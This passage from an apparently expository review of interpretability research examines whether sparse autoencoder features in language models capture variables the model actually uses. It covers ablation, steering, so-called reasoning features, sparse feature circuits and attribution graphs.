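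Feature selection could have contributed to this result. The features were chosen for having decoder directions that resemble a word's embedding, and subtracting such a direction may lower the word's logit for that reason alone. But the effect was still significant in eight of nine tests against features whose directions resembled embeddings just as closely.

A model can use a direction that is not one of its own variables. If SAE features were the model's variables, a feature for a given word should matter about equally whichever SAE found it. Cho and colleagues tested two families of SAE on the same model, Gemma-3-1B. They ablated each feature, converted the stream at that layer into logits, and checked whether the word had stayed within twice its previous rank. It had for 91 per cent of the features from GemmaScope, a set of SAEs released by Google, but for only 68 per cent of those from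 BatchTopK SAEs. A word that keeps its rank must still be present in the stream in some other form, so many of the GemmaScope features captured only part of the model's information about the word.

For a third family, LlamaScope, the word kept its rank for 96 to 98 per cent of features. Cho and colleagues stress this contrast, but the LlamaScope figures come from Llama-3.1-8B and DeepSeek-R1-8B rather than a Gemma model, so the models may account for some of the difference. The comparison on Gemma-3-1B avoids this problem and suggests that the difference there comes from the SAEs. In a separate comparison of features for the same words on two Gemma models, the BatchTopK features also disturbed later layers more than the GemmaScope features did.

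### The same feature in different contexts

Testing one word's logit can hide how much a feature's effect varies. Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, ablated the same feature in many contexts and recorded the change in the model's logits each time. They used Gemma-2-2B and three types of SAE, each with about 65,000 features, on the residual stream after layer 12. These changes would all point in one direction if a feature always did the same thing to the output, but few features behaved this way.

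They distinguish "value-like" features, which relate to stored facts, from "pointer-like" ones, which relate to operations on whatever the prompt contains. They looked for value-like features that control the country a model assigns to a city. For pointer-like features, they used tasks such as copying random words or applying made-up rules, for example "Every storpist is a stopin". The effects of value-like features more often had a simple structure, though it usually covered several directions. The effects of pointer-like features were mostly scattered.

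A model can use a feature even if ablating it has scattered effects. A feature that helps an attention head find the right word to copy will affect a different logit whenever that word changes. Similarly, some heads in the indirect object circuit pass on the position of a name rather than the name itself. Even a value-like feature can have several effects if several components read it. If the model uses a Texas feature to find both the state's capital and its largest city, ablating that feature will lower the logit for "Austin" after one question and "Houston" after the other.

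The finding counts against inferring the computation from a list of variables, because what a feature does depends on which components read it in a given context. Hoang and colleagues conclude that a feature can be interpretable and causally important without being a stable direction for steering. They ran the model on SAE reconstructions without adding back the error, so the effects may differ somewhat in the unmodified model.

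### A dictionary tested against a known circuit

Researchers usually don't know which variables a language model uses, so they can't check an SAE against them. The indirect object task is an exception, because the circuit that Wang and colleagues found depends on three variables: the name to output, the repeated name, and which of them comes first. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2025) used these variables to evaluate SAEs on GPT-2 small in *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control*.

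They first built a dictionary by hand. To get a vector for "the indirect object is John", they averaged an attention head's activation over all prompts where this was true and subtracted the average over all prompts. To change the indirect object from John to Mary, they subtracted John's vector and added Mary's. They counted an edit as successful if the model then predicted the same word as it did with the real activation from a prompt where the indirect object was Mary. The handmade vectors did well on this test.

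The researchers then tried to make the same edits by removing one feature and adding another in SAEs trained on the heads in the circuit. Standard SAEs trained only on indirect object sentences did much worse than the handmade dictionary, and SAEs trained on general web text did worse still. But newer types of SAE, especially Top-K SAEs trained on the task, came close to the handmade dictionary. The researchers also trained SAEs with fixed, random decoder directions. These performed much worse, so the successful SAEs had learned something relevant to the task.

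In the first version of their paper, Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2024) concluded that SAEs fell short of the handmade dictionary, but that verdict has since changed. They had tested only standard SAEs, and with those trained on web text, they often had to change 32 or more features to get a noticeable effect. The later result is good evidence that an SAE can find variables the model uses, at least when the SAE has the right design and training data.

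However, the conditions were favourable. The researchers knew which heads to study and trained the best SAEs on sentences built from the task's templates. They also set the Top-K SAEs to use three features at a time, as in the handmade dictionary. Someone who didn't already know the circuit would have had no reason to choose three.

An SAE can also miss a variable that the model uses. Makelov and colleagues describe one name-mover head whose queries contain both the indirect object and the repeated name. Removing either name from the queries changed the logit difference by about 0.5, so both mattered. But across a wide range of training settings, their SAEs learned clear features for many of the indirect objects and few for the repeated names. The vectors for the indirect objects were slightly longer, and the reconstruction loss gives more weight to longer vectors, whatever their importance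 to the model's answer. When the researchers shortened the indirect-object vectors, the SAEs found more features for the repeated names.

Many features had clear labels that matched the known function of the heads where they appeared, and Makelov and colleagues say some suggested details of the circuit that nobody had reported. A dictionary can therefore help researchers form hypotheses about a mechanism. But the features alone would not have revealed that the name movers depend on the S-inhibition heads. Wang and colleagues had established this dependence by path patching.

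Makelov and colleagues needed more than the list of vectors to recover connections of this kind. They calculated how pairs of vectors from the handmade dictionary interact through the weights that determine where a head attends. Most interactions were close to zero, and the few large ones were those expected from the known circuit.

### What successful steering supports

The most direct reply to doubts about SAE features is that people can use them to control a model. On AxBench, a benchmark for steering, SAEs had done worse than simple baselines. Jørgensen and Hansen argue that poor labels were largely the reason. They labelled features for Gemma-2-9b-it by comparing when each one fired on Stack Exchange posts with the tags users had given those posts, such as "baseball". They then steered the model with the best-matching features, choosing a separate strength for each. A language model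 rated the resulting texts for fluency, for following the instruction and for including the concept.

With these labels, SAEs came close to LoRA, which fine-tunes a small set of added weights, but did worse than asking for the topic in the prompt. Jørgensen and Hansen also tried selecting features by their activations alone, without the step that measured how features affect the output, and performance fell only modestly. They describe the features selected this way as "surprisingly causal".

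The steering results are compatible with the proof by Guo and colleagues. The proof shows that activations don't guarantee an effect, while the steering results show that activations and effects often go together for well-labelled topics. This is plausible for a topic such as baseball, because the words that reveal the topic in a text are also the words the model should produce when writing about it. It is less clear for an intermediate step in a calculation, which may never appear in the output.

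Successful steering strongly supports the premise that people can interpret SAE features, because it confirms the labels by a different method from the one that produced them. It only partly supports the premise about use. Later layers must respond to the direction, but perhaps only at a strength that never occurs naturally, and Jørgensen and Hansen call steering a form of "controlled damage" to the model. Steering doesn't support the premise that knowing the variables amounts to knowing the computation. Setting T to 2 makes both Model 1 and Model 3 favour "Austin", so a judge who saw only their answers would rate both as successes, even though only Model 1 uses T to answer ordinary questions about capitals.

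## Features that have been called reasoning features

It is harder to tell whether a steered model is reasoning than whether it is writing about baseball, because a feature that responds only to the vocabulary of a chain of thought may look just like one that responds to the reasoning.

### Choosing features by vocabulary

In *I Have Covered All the Bases Here*, Galichin, Dontsov and colleagues (2026) looked for reasoning features in DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, an open model trained to write long chains of thought. Their SAE had 65,536 features and covered layer 19. They hypothesised that words such as "wait" and "perhaps" mark the moments when the model is reasoning internally.

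To find such words, they compared DeepSeek-R1's chains of thought with reference solutions to the same problems and looked for words that were much more frequent in the chains of thought. They then filtered out most words that are common in books and chose the final ten by hand. An extended version of the paper (Galichin, Dontsov and colleagues, 2025) lists them: "alternatively", "hmm", "maybe", "wait", "perhaps", "let me", "therefore", "however", "but" and "another".

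They scored every feature by how strongly it favours these words:

ReasonScore = p_near × H^0.7 − p_far

Here p_near is the feature's share of the SAE's total activity near the ten words, from two tokens before a word to three tokens after it, and p_far is its share everywhere else. H measures how evenly the feature responds to the ten words, from 0 if it responds to only one of them to 1 if it responds equally to all. A feature that fires only near "wait" therefore can't score above zero, and one that divides its activity equally between two words keeps 43 per cent of p_near. But a feature for hesitant or conversational language in general could score very well.

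Galichin and colleagues read the passages that activated the 200 highest-scoring features and kept 46 that seemed to represent uncertainty, exploration or reflection. They also steered the model with each of the 46 and had GPT-4o describe what changed. The two methods sometimes gave different labels. Feature 61104, for example, fired on text that expressed uncertainty, but GPT-4o put it in a group of features that add analogies and conceptual depth.

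#### Steering with the selected features

Galichin and colleagues then tested whether steering improved the model's answers. They added each feature's direction at twice its highest recorded activation. On MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, nine of the 46 features raised accuracy by at least half a percentage point, 29 made little difference or lowered it slightly, and eight lowered it by up to four points. They also tested the nine best, along with one that shortened the model's answers, on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, and GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions. The table gives some results, with accuracy based on a majority vote over four attempts.

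| Feature | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | GPQA Diamond | Average tokens on MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 53.3% | 93.2% | 50.0% | 3,900 |
| 4395 (reflection) | 56.7% | 95.4% | 52.0% | 4,100 |
| 16778 | 56.7% | 94.0% | 51.0% | 4,700 |
| 61104 (uncertainty) | 66.7% | 95.0% | 53.0% | 3,600 |
| 3942 | 56.7% | 93.0% | 46.5% | 3,400 |

According to the paper's abstract, steering raised performance by 2.2 per cent and lengthened the reasoning by 20.5 per cent. Both figures are for MATH-500, but they come from different features, 4395 and 16778. Steering with feature 61104 produced the largest gain on AIME while slightly shortening the chains of thought, so longer reasoning can't explain all the improvements. AIME 2024 has only 30 problems, and that gain amounts to four of them. The gains on MATH-500 are somewhat inflated because the researchers used the same benchmark to pick the features.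 The gains on AIME and GPQA don't have this problem, and steering with six of the seven features for which the paper gives full results beat the unsteered model on both.

These results support the claim that changing the features changes the output and sometimes improves it. They don't show that the unsteered model uses the features to solve problems, because the researchers pushed the features' activations well beyond their normal range. The table compares steering each feature only with no steering, so we can't tell whether steering in another direction at the same strength would have helped too.

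#### Do the words themselves matter?

Galichin and colleagues also prevented the model from writing any of the ten words in its chains of thought. Its accuracy on AIME was 20.0 per cent, compared with an average of 48.6 per cent when they banned ten random words instead. On GPQA, the figures were 41.9 and 48.5 per cent.

This is good evidence that the words affect what the model does next. The model generates each word based on the text so far, and after "wait" it is likely to check the previous step, which it might never do otherwise. But this effect comes from the word being in the text, so it would occur even if the features near "wait" only helped the model choose that word.

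Their other experiment tested whether the features come from the training that turned an ordinary model into a reasoning model. They took an SAE trained on the base model, Llama-3.1-8B, and continued training it after switching to the reasoning model, to reasoning text, or to both. They counted one of the 46 features as present if the new SAE had a decoder direction with a cosine similarity to it of at least 0.7. The new SAE had 4 per cent of the features when only the text was switched, none when only the model was switched, and 51 or 60 per cent when both were switched, depending on the order of training.

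If these features detected only words, they should have appeared when the base model read text full of "wait" and "perhaps", so the 4 per cent figure counts against that view. But the original SAE was trained on the reasoning model and reasoning text, so any of its features might match best under those conditions. Comparing a random sample of its other features in the same way would show whether the 46 are unusual. Galichin and colleagues acknowledge that their method would miss a feature whose direction had rotated during the model's training.

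### Steering a reasoning strategy

A more specific goal is to make a model use a particular reasoning strategy. In *Controllable LLM Reasoning via Sparse Autoencoder-Based Steering*, Fang, Wang and colleagues (2026) did this for five strategies: restating the problem, planning, backtracking, verifying a result by another method, and exploring a hypothesis. They used the same DeepSeek model, as well as Qwen3-8B.

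In one study, researchers selected features by their effects on the output. First, they multiplied each feature's decoder direction by the matrix that converts the residual stream into logits, which estimates how much the feature raises each token's logit. They kept features for which the ten tokens with the largest increases included at least two keywords for a strategy. Then they steered the model with each remaining feature, and GPT-4o judged whether the next 512 tokens showed the strategy more clearly than an unsteered continuation did. The feature that succeeded most often became the control for that strategy.

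Three language models voted on whether each method succeeded on new problems. Steering with the chosen features succeeded 76 per cent of the time on AIME and 87 per cent on GPQA, compared with 62 and 72 per cent for steering with directions computed from labelled examples of each strategy, and 41 and 49 per cent for raising the logits of the keywords. In one example, raising the logit of "another" made the model write that it would check "another value", but it kept testing numbers as before. Steering with the SAE feature made it look for another approach to the problem.

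Fang and colleagues conclude that the features encode strategies at a deeper level than keywords, but a simpler explanation is possible. They trained their main SAEs on the last layer, after which the model only rescales the residual stream and converts it into logits. No attention head or MLP block processes the added direction. Steering at this layer therefore raises the logits of some tokens and lowers those of others at every step, and it can affect later reasoning only through the words the model writes. The feature may do better than keyword boosting because it adjusts the whole vocabulary by suitable amounts instead of a short list of words. In Qwen3-8B, however, features from other layers beyond the twentieth also gave strong control, and later blocks can process those.

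The method is useful in either case. Fang and colleagues took problems that the models had got wrong, added "wait" to the end of the reasoning, and steered the continuation with a strategy chosen by a separately trained network. On MATH-500, the DeepSeek model corrected 33 per cent of its errors with steering, compared with 21 per cent with "wait" alone. The average improvement across both models and three benchmarks was 7 percentage points. Part of this improvement may come from choosing a suitable strategy for each problem, since steering with directions from labelled examples did only about 5 points worse than steering with SAE features.

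Like the work of Galichin and colleagues, this shows that changing a feature changes what the model writes, here in a predictable and fairly specific way. Fang and colleagues also tested ReasonScore on their own SAEs. Only 33 per cent of the features it selected for the DeepSeek model could be used to steer a strategy, compared with 61 per cent of those selected by their effect on logits. The comparison is biased towards the logit method because last-layer features act directly on the logits, but it confirms that firing near reasoning words is a poor guide to what a feature does.

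### Thinking and not thinking

Cheng and colleagues ran DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B in two modes, one where it wrote its usual chain of thought and one where they forced it to leave the chain of thought empty and answer directly. They trained a separate SAE for each mode and concluded that thinking uses a few strongly active features that stay much the same whatever the difficulty, while direct answering uses a broader and more variable set.

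The activations partly fit this description. Feature 4416, the most active in the thinking mode, had an average activation of 75.2 on easy problems and 73.9 on hard ones. But the strongest feature in the direct mode was just as stable, averaging 60.5 and 59.5. Like feature 4416, it accounted for all of the 100 most strongly activating tokens on hard problems. The two differed mainly on easy problems, where feature 4416 accounted for 82 of the top 100 tokens and the direct-mode feature accounted for 37.

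Feature strengths are difficult to compare across the two modes because the two SAEs were trained on different text, with different batch sizes and numbers of passes through the data. By the end of training, both SAEs kept exactly 20 features per token, so neither mode could have fewer active features per token than the other. Training a single SAE on both modes and looking at which of its features each mode activates could avoid the problem.

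Cheng and colleagues also weakened three of the most active features while the model was thinking. The output lost some of its mathematical formatting, including the box that should contain the final answer. When they suppressed feature 28634, the model tended to keep writing, and it repeated itself and commented on its own thinking more. They interpret this as evidence that reasoning and the structure of the text are tightly coupled.

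Weakening a feature keeps it between zero and its natural value, so these experiments are better evidence of ordinary use than steering at twice the maximum. They show the model using the features to produce well-formed mathematical text that ends in the right place. Counting formatting or self-monitoring words can't establish whether it also uses them to derive intermediate results. The researchers chose the features for their large total activation, so removing them also makes a large change to the residual stream, which could disrupt the output for reasons that have little to do with reasoning.

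### Three criteria for a reasoning feature

Many studies find reasoning features by contrastive selection, which means choosing the features whose activation differs most between two sets of text, such as chains of thought and ordinary prose. Ma and colleagues treat the result as a hypothesis to test. They call a feature a genuine reasoning feature only if it meets three criteria:

- It fires reliably on text that involves reasoning, and much less on other text.
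- It does not fire on other text just because the text contains phrases such as "therefore" or "let us consider".
- It keeps firing when someone rewrites the reasoning in another style without changing its logic.

For reasoning text, they used chains of thought for 1,000 hard mathematics problems and a second collection covering more general questions. Ordinary web text served as the contrast. They cut every text to 64 tokens, recorded each feature's highest activation in it, and computed Cohen's d:

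d = (mean on reasoning text − mean on other text) / pooled standard deviation

A d of 1 means the two averages are one standard deviation apart. The 100 features with the highest d became the candidates. This procedure was repeated for 22 configurations, which covered six models, several layers, both reasoning collections and two alternatives to d.

The candidate features depended heavily on which reasoning text was used. For the same layer of the same Gemma-3 model, the two collections of text shared between 11 and 32 of their top 100 features. A feature for reasoning in general should have ranked highly on both.

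#### Token injection

To test the second criterion, Ma and colleagues found the tokens and short phrases that activated each candidate feature most strongly in the reasoning text. They then added three of these tokens, or one or two of the phrases, to passages of ordinary web text and measured the change in the feature's activation. They counted a rise of at least 0.2 standard deviations as a response if it was statistically significant. They tried eight insertion methods and used the result of whichever worked best for each feature.

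In the 14 main configurations, between 45 and 90 per cent of the candidates responded, and between 23 and 66 per cent showed a rise of at least 0.8 standard deviations. In two older Gemma models, no more than 8 per cent of candidates responded that strongly, and in two configurations only 43 per cent responded at all.

For one layer of Gemma-3-12B, injecting words into ordinary text raised the median activation of the candidate features from 26 to 69, less than half of the 144 on reasoning text. The average rose from 417 to 550, almost reaching the 558 on reasoning text, but a few very active features dominate the averages.

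#### Searching for counterexamples

For each configuration, Ma and colleagues examined up to 20 of the candidates that did not respond to injected words. They gave Google's language model Gemini 3 Pro the text that activated a feature and asked it to guess what the feature detects. Based on its guess, Gemini then wrote ordinary text that should activate the feature and paraphrases of the reasoning text that should not. Ordinary text counted as a false positive if it produced at least half of the feature's highest activation on the reasoning samples. A paraphrase counted as a false negative if it produced less than 5 per cent of that maximum. The search stopped after three of each or after ten rounds.

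They examined 248 features from the main configurations and 117 from the additional models in this way, and found no genuine reasoning features. One feature had seemed to detect planning, but it also fired on an account of someone effectively, comprehensively and thoroughly filtering a colony's water supply. It did not fire on a plain solution to a subtraction problem about stickers, although it had fired on a version that began by saying the writer needed to examine the numbers.

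These experiments included the DeepSeek model and the SAE that Galichin and colleagues trained for it. Of the 100 candidates, 77 responded to injected words on the mathematics problems and 59 did on the general questions. Gemini examined 40 of the remaining candidates and found counterexamples for all of them. But Ma and colleagues selected these candidates by Cohen's d rather than ReasonScore, so the result doesn't directly refute the interpretation of the 46 features.

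#### Steering again

Ma and colleagues also steered Gemma-3-12B with its top three candidates at one layer, again at twice the highest recorded activation:

| Benchmark | No steering | Feature 1053 | Feature 0 | Feature 578 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 26.7% | 20.0% | 10.0% | 26.7% |
| GPQA Diamond | 37.9% | 13.6% | 20.2% | 33.3% |

Ma and colleagues' abstract describes the changes from steering as minimal, but steering with two of the features cut the GPQA score by roughly half or more. Guessing among four options would give about 25 per cent, so a score of 13.6 per cent suggests that the steered model often failed to give a usable answer. The steering was probably too strong for this model, and the result is therefore weak evidence about whether the features represent reasoning. Ma and colleagues say that steering performance is not a reliable indicator of this, and the same caution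 applies to the gains that Galichin and colleagues report.

### Why sparsity may favour cues

Ma and colleagues suggest a reason why SAEs might pick up the vocabulary of reasoning instead of the reasoning itself. In their simplified model, an activation during reasoning has two parts:

h = a·v₁ + b·g

The direction v₁ represents a fixed cue, such as the one for "wait". The vector g represents everything that varies from one piece of reasoning to the next. It is random and spreads evenly over the other k − 1 directions, with an average squared length of 1. The analysis assumes a perfect dictionary, with one feature for each of the k directions, all at right angles, and looks for the code that minimises the reconstruction error plus λ times the total activation.

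Because the directions are at right angles, each coordinate can be handled separately. The best code moves every coordinate towards zero by λ/2 and sets any coordinate smaller than that to zero. The cue loses λ/2 once. The varying part has to pay in every coordinate, and the more directions it covers, the smaller each coordinate is. Their theorem says that the share of its energy, or squared length, that survives in the code is at most

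√(2/π) · exp(−u²/2) / u, where u = λ√(k − 1) / (2b)

u is the threshold λ/2 divided by the typical size of a coordinate. The results below are for λ = b, and the last column uses the exact formula from their proof.

| Directions, k − 1 | Typical coordinate | u | Upper bound on surviving energy | Exact share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.5b | 1 | 48% | 15% |
| 16 | 0.25b | 2 | 5% | 1.2% |
| 64 | 0.125b | 4 | 0.007% | 0.0006% |

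A cue with the same total energy (a = b) would keep half its strength, and so a quarter of its energy, in every row. With 64 directions, almost nothing of the reasoning would remain except the cue, even though the dictionary contains all the right directions.

The theorem assumes, but does not establish, that reasoning is spread evenly over many directions and that its only constant part is a cue. The constant direction v₁ could just as well represent the fact that the model is checking its work, in which case the SAE would preserve what researchers are looking for. And if the varying part consists of a few hundred recurring kinds of step, a dictionary with 65,536 features has room for one feature per kind, each adding little to the sparsity penalty.

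The result is also much weaker for Top-K SAEs, for which Ma and colleagues prove a separate bound. With 20 active features, as in the SAEs of Cheng and colleagues, that bound is uninformative unless the reasoning covers at least about 300 directions. Ma and colleagues present the theory as motivation for their experiments, which is fair.

### How far the critique goes

Ma and colleagues call their definition intentionally strict. It requires a single feature to respond to every kind and style of reasoning. A feature for backtracking would fail because much reasoning contains no backtracking. The Texas feature in the question about Dallas would also fail because it fires on road maps and weather reports too, yet it could carry the intermediate conclusion in a real inference. The experiments therefore show that contrastive selection didn't find a general reasoning detector, but SAE features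 may still play a part in reasoning.

The criteria also depend on how reasoning is defined. Some of Gemini's false positives describe how to get hikers safely over a mountain pass or how to pack china, and working out the steps to a goal is arguably a form of reasoning. Some of the paraphrases, such as the one about stickers, replace a writer's deliberation with a summary of the solution. A feature that tracks deciding what to do next should not activate on the summary. This is harder to judge from 64-token extracts, which are long enough to state a plan but seldom long enough to show someone carrying it out. The tests also ran the models on existing text rather than having them solve the problems.

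Ma and colleagues report no positive control. They could have run the same procedure on features whose meaning is well established, or on an artificial model with a known reasoning variable, to check that a good feature can pass. Without such a check, a result of zero out of 248 could mean that the features are bad or that the test is impossible to pass.

The test may be too strict, because a persistent search can find enough errors to reject a fairly good detector. Gemini could write up to 50 candidates of each type. If a feature handled 90 per cent of them correctly and the outcomes were independent, there would still be an 89 per cent chance of at least three false positives, and a 79 per cent chance of at least three false positives and three false negatives. But most features failed much sooner. For three quarters of the 153 features whose round counts Ma and colleagues report, the search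 ended within two rounds, or ten candidates of each type. A feature that was right 90 per cent of the time would fail that quickly in only about one case in 200. Counterexamples were therefore easy to find for most of these features, at least by Gemini's standard of what counts as reasoning.

Ma and colleagues leave open the possibility that reasoning is spread over many features, so that a combination tracks it but no single feature does. Researchers could test this by training a classifier on all the features together and checking its output under the same injections and paraphrases. If the combination passed where each feature failed, the problem would be looking for one feature at a time, and labelling features individually couldn't reveal the reasoning.

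#### Features for chunks of text

Another reply to the critique is that token-level SAEs work at the wrong scale. A step of reasoning usually takes a sentence or more, but an ordinary SAE reconstructs each token's activation separately. It may learn a feature for "wait" simply because words like "wait" vary from one token to the next. A chunk-level SAE is trained on vectors that each represent a longer stretch of text. If each vector is an average over a sentence, for example, the details of individual words partly cancel and whatever persists through the sentence stands out.

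The reply is a partly valid objection to the token-level results, but it doesn't remove the confound, because style also persists through a sentence. An average over a passage full of "I need to" and "let me check" will reflect those phrases. Chunk-level features would have to pass the same tests with paraphrases and misleading text. Token-level SAEs are also less narrow than the reply implies, since attention heads have already brought information from earlier tokens into each vector.

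Averaging also takes the dictionary further from the model's own computation, because later layers use the vectors at individual tokens and no part of the model uses their average over a sentence. Researchers who found a chunk-level feature for backtracking would still have to find where in the individual activations that information is stored and which components use it.

### What a perfect detector would leave out

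A feature that passed all three criteria would fire whenever a text involved reasoning, in any style, and would not fire on imitations of reasoning. It would be valuable for checking whether a model had worked out an answer or merely adopted the tone of someone doing so.

But the feature would be equally active when the model added 57 and 39 and when it inferred that Dallas is in Texas. With the same value in both cases, it could not represent the digit to carry in the first or the state in the second. A reasoning mechanism needs variables that differ between the two cases, and the criteria select for a feature that stays the same. Its activation would reliably indicate that the model was deriving something, but researchers would still have to look elsewhere in the model for the conclusions and the steps that connected them.

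## Circuits built out of sparse features

To find the steps of a computation, researchers can train sparse dictionaries at many points in a model and measure how features at one point affect features at another. Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, did this for Pythia-70M, a very small open language model. At every layer, they trained separate SAEs on the outputs of the attention and MLP blocks and on the residual stream. Each SAE had 64 times as many features as the activation had dimensions.

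### Measuring effects between features

Because an SAE's reconstruction and its error add up to the original activation, Marks and colleagues could express the model's computation on a prompt in terms of features and errors without changing the output. The errors made up 1 to 15 per cent of the variance, and the researchers kept them in the graph as separate nodes.

To find out which nodes matter, they compared pairs of prompts such as "The teacher" and "The teachers". Their measure m was the log-probability of "are" minus that of "is". The indirect effect of a node is the change in m when the node takes the value it has on the other prompt and everything before it stays the same. This is patching applied to a single feature. Patching every feature separately would take too long, so they estimated the effects with gradients:

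IE ≈ (∂m/∂a) × (a₂ − a₁)

Here a₁ is the node's value on the original prompt and a₂ is its value on the other prompt. A single backward pass gives the gradient for every node.

The estimate can fail where the model is strongly nonlinear. Suppose m = 10·ReLU(a − 1), with a₁ = 0.5 and a₂ = 2. Patching raises m from 0 to 10, but the gradient at 0.5 is 0, so the estimated effect is 0. Marks and colleagues saw such underestimates in the earliest layers and corrected for them by averaging the gradient over ten points between the two values. In the example, the gradient is 10 at seven of these points and 0 at the other three, so the average is 7 and the estimate is 7 × 1.5 = 10.5.

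They estimated the effect of each edge in a similar way, then kept the nodes and edges whose effects exceeded a threshold. On four kinds of sentence that test subject–verb agreement, fewer than 100 nodes accounted for most of the model's performance. Ablating a few of these nodes destroyed that performance. These scores leave out the earliest layers, where features often respond to particular words that didn't occur in the test sentences.

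Marks and colleagues labelled a whole circuit by hand for one kind of sentence. After "The athlete that the managers like", the model should continue with "does", although the nearest noun is plural. Some features detect whether the main subject is singular or plural and promote matching verb forms. Others detect the boundaries of the relative clause and help carry the subject's number to the end of the clause. To keep the labelling manageable, the researchers restricted this circuit to 86 nodes. Its faithfulness was only 0.21, so this plausible explanation covers about a fifth of the behaviour.

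Tracing circuits can also reveal that one behaviour has several causes. Marks and colleagues automatically grouped passages where Pythia-70M seemed to be making the same kind of prediction. In one group the next word was "to", and two features in the circuit promoted it separately, one after words that take an infinitive and the other after the object of a verb or preposition.

### Removing a gender cue

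Marks and colleagues also used a circuit to repair a classifier. They trained the classifier on Pythia-70M's activations to distinguish biographies of professors from biographies of nurses. All the professors in the training data were men and all the nurses were women, so the classifier could succeed by detecting gender.

They traced a circuit of 67 features behind the classifier's decisions and read the text on which each feature fired. They judged 55 of the features irrelevant to profession, including some that promote words associated with women, and set those 55 to zero. Then they tested the classifier on equal numbers of male and female professors and nurses. In the table, "gender" is how well the classifier's answers predict gender instead of profession, so 50 per cent is ideal. The last column gives its lowest accuracy among the four groups.

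| Classifier | Profession | Gender | Worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.9% | 87.4% | 24.4% |
| With 55 features removed | 88.5% | 54.0% | 76.0% |
| With 55 features removed, then retrained | 93.1% | 52.0% | 89.0% |
| Trained on balanced data | 93.0% | 49.4% | 91.9% |

The retrained classifier did almost as well as one trained on balanced data, although its own training data included only male professors and female nurses. This is strong evidence that the original classifier used the 55 features on ordinary biographies. But the repair relied on the features' labels and their effects on the output and didn't use the edges between them, so its success doesn't show that the edges were right.

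### What happens between two SAEs

An edge between two SAE features can be real without explaining the computation between them. The earlier toy model computes the logit of "Austin" as 10·ReLU(T + K − 1), where T is 1 if the prompt concerns Texas and K is 1 if it asks for a capital. One SAE reads the residual stream before the MLP block and has features for T and K. Another reads the stream after the block and has a feature for "Austin", which has an activation of 10 when T and K are both 1.

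Ablating T or K alone lowers this activation by 10, so the two effects add up to 20, twice the activation itself. On a prompt that concerns Texas but doesn't ask for a capital, ablating T has no effect. The measurements are correct, but the rule that both inputs must be present operates inside the block, which neither SAE covers. A third SAE on the MLP's output wouldn't help much, because the block has already applied the rule by then.

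A transcoder can show how the block combines its inputs because it imitates the block itself. In the example, one transcoder feature could receive T and K with a weight of 1 each, subtract 1, apply ReLU and write 10 times the result in the direction of "Austin". A reader can see from these weights that the feature needs both inputs.

The transcoder might instead learn one feature for "Dallas and capital" and another for "Houston and capital", if those cities also have directions in the stream. On every natural prompt, this would reproduce the MLP's output just as well, again with at most one active feature, so the training loss would be the same. A researcher who read these weights would wrongly conclude that the model stores a separate answer for each city. A circuit of transcoder features is therefore a hypothesis about the model, which researchers have to test by intervening on the model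 itself.

### How to build an attribution graph

Ameisen and colleagues build their graphs with a cross-layer transcoder. Each of its features reads the residual stream at one layer and can write to the output of that layer's MLP and all later ones:

a(ℓ) = JumpReLU(W_enc(ℓ) · x(ℓ))

ŷ(ℓ) = W_dec(1→ℓ) · a(1) + … + W_dec(ℓ→ℓ) · a(ℓ)

Here x(ℓ) is the residual stream at layer ℓ, a(ℓ) holds the activations of the features that read from it, and ŷ(ℓ) is the approximation of that layer's MLP output. JumpReLU sets values below a threshold to zero and leaves the rest unchanged. Training penalises approximation errors at all layers and also penalises feature activity. If several MLPs in a row strengthen the same information, a cross-layer transcoder can represent it with one feature instead of the one per layer that separate transcoders would need, which makes the graphs much simpler.

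Putting these features in place of the MLPs gives a replacement model, which still differs noticeably from the original. To trace a single prompt, Ameisen and colleagues remove the difference on that prompt:

1. They run the original model and save its MLP outputs.
2. They also save its attention patterns, which record how much each head attends to each position. The replacement model uses these saved patterns instead of computing its own.
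3. They do the same with normalisation, a step in which the model divides the stream by a number that depends on the whole vector. The saved number becomes a constant.
4. At each layer and position, they add whatever the transcoder failed to reproduce as an error node.

The adjusted replacement model gives exactly the same output as the original on this prompt. Its only remaining nonlinearities are the thresholds of the features, so the input to each feature is a sum of separate contributions. The contribution from a source s to a target t is the weight of an edge in the graph:

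A = a_s · w_{s→t}

The first factor is the source feature's activation. The second adds up all the linear paths from the source's decoder to the target's encoder, both directly through the residual stream and through attention heads.

Suppose a "say Austin" feature has a threshold of 1.5. A Texas feature at the same position has an activation of 2 and a weight of 0.7, so its edge is 2 × 0.7 = 1.4. A "capital" feature at an earlier position has an activation of 3. An attention head attends to that position with a strength of 0.4, and the vector it copies has a dot product of 0.5 with the target's encoder. The weight is therefore 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2, and the edge is 3 × 0.2 = 0.6. If an error node adds another 0.1, the total input is 2.1, which is above the threshold, so the "say Austin" feature activates at 2.1.

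The edge from Texas correctly measures its share of this sum, but it doesn't predict the effect of removing Texas. Without Texas, the input would be 0.7, below the threshold, so the target would fall from 2.1 to 0. Because attention is frozen, the graph also shows only that a head carried information from "capital", not why the head attended to that word. When the model completes "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG", the word "National" has almost no influence in the graph. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that it mainly affects where the heads attend.

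#### Pruning and testing the graph

Even a short prompt can produce millions of edges. Ameisen and colleagues therefore keep only the nodes and edges that most influence the output, directly or through other nodes. This typically removes nine tenths of the nodes and a fifth of the explained behaviour. The hundreds of nodes that remain are still too many to read one by one, so the researchers group similar ones by hand. In the acronym example, three features respond to "digital" in different spellings and contexts. Only the word's first letter matters for this prompt, so they form one group.

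Researchers test the graph on the original model by changing the activations in one group of features, usually to a negative multiple of their normal value, and checking whether other groups and the output change as the graph predicts. Features are never negative in an ordinary run, so these interventions don't meet Craver and colleagues' condition that strengths should match across experiments.

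Some apparent confirmations are also automatic, because the procedure holds the layers where the researchers intervene at the values implied by the graph's direct effects. Features in those layers therefore have to behave as predicted. For this reason, the companion paper *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025), which applies the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, gives most weight to changes in the model's output. The researchers chose the labels and groups before seeing the intervention results, which makes it harder to adjust an interpretation afterwards.

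### From Dallas to Austin

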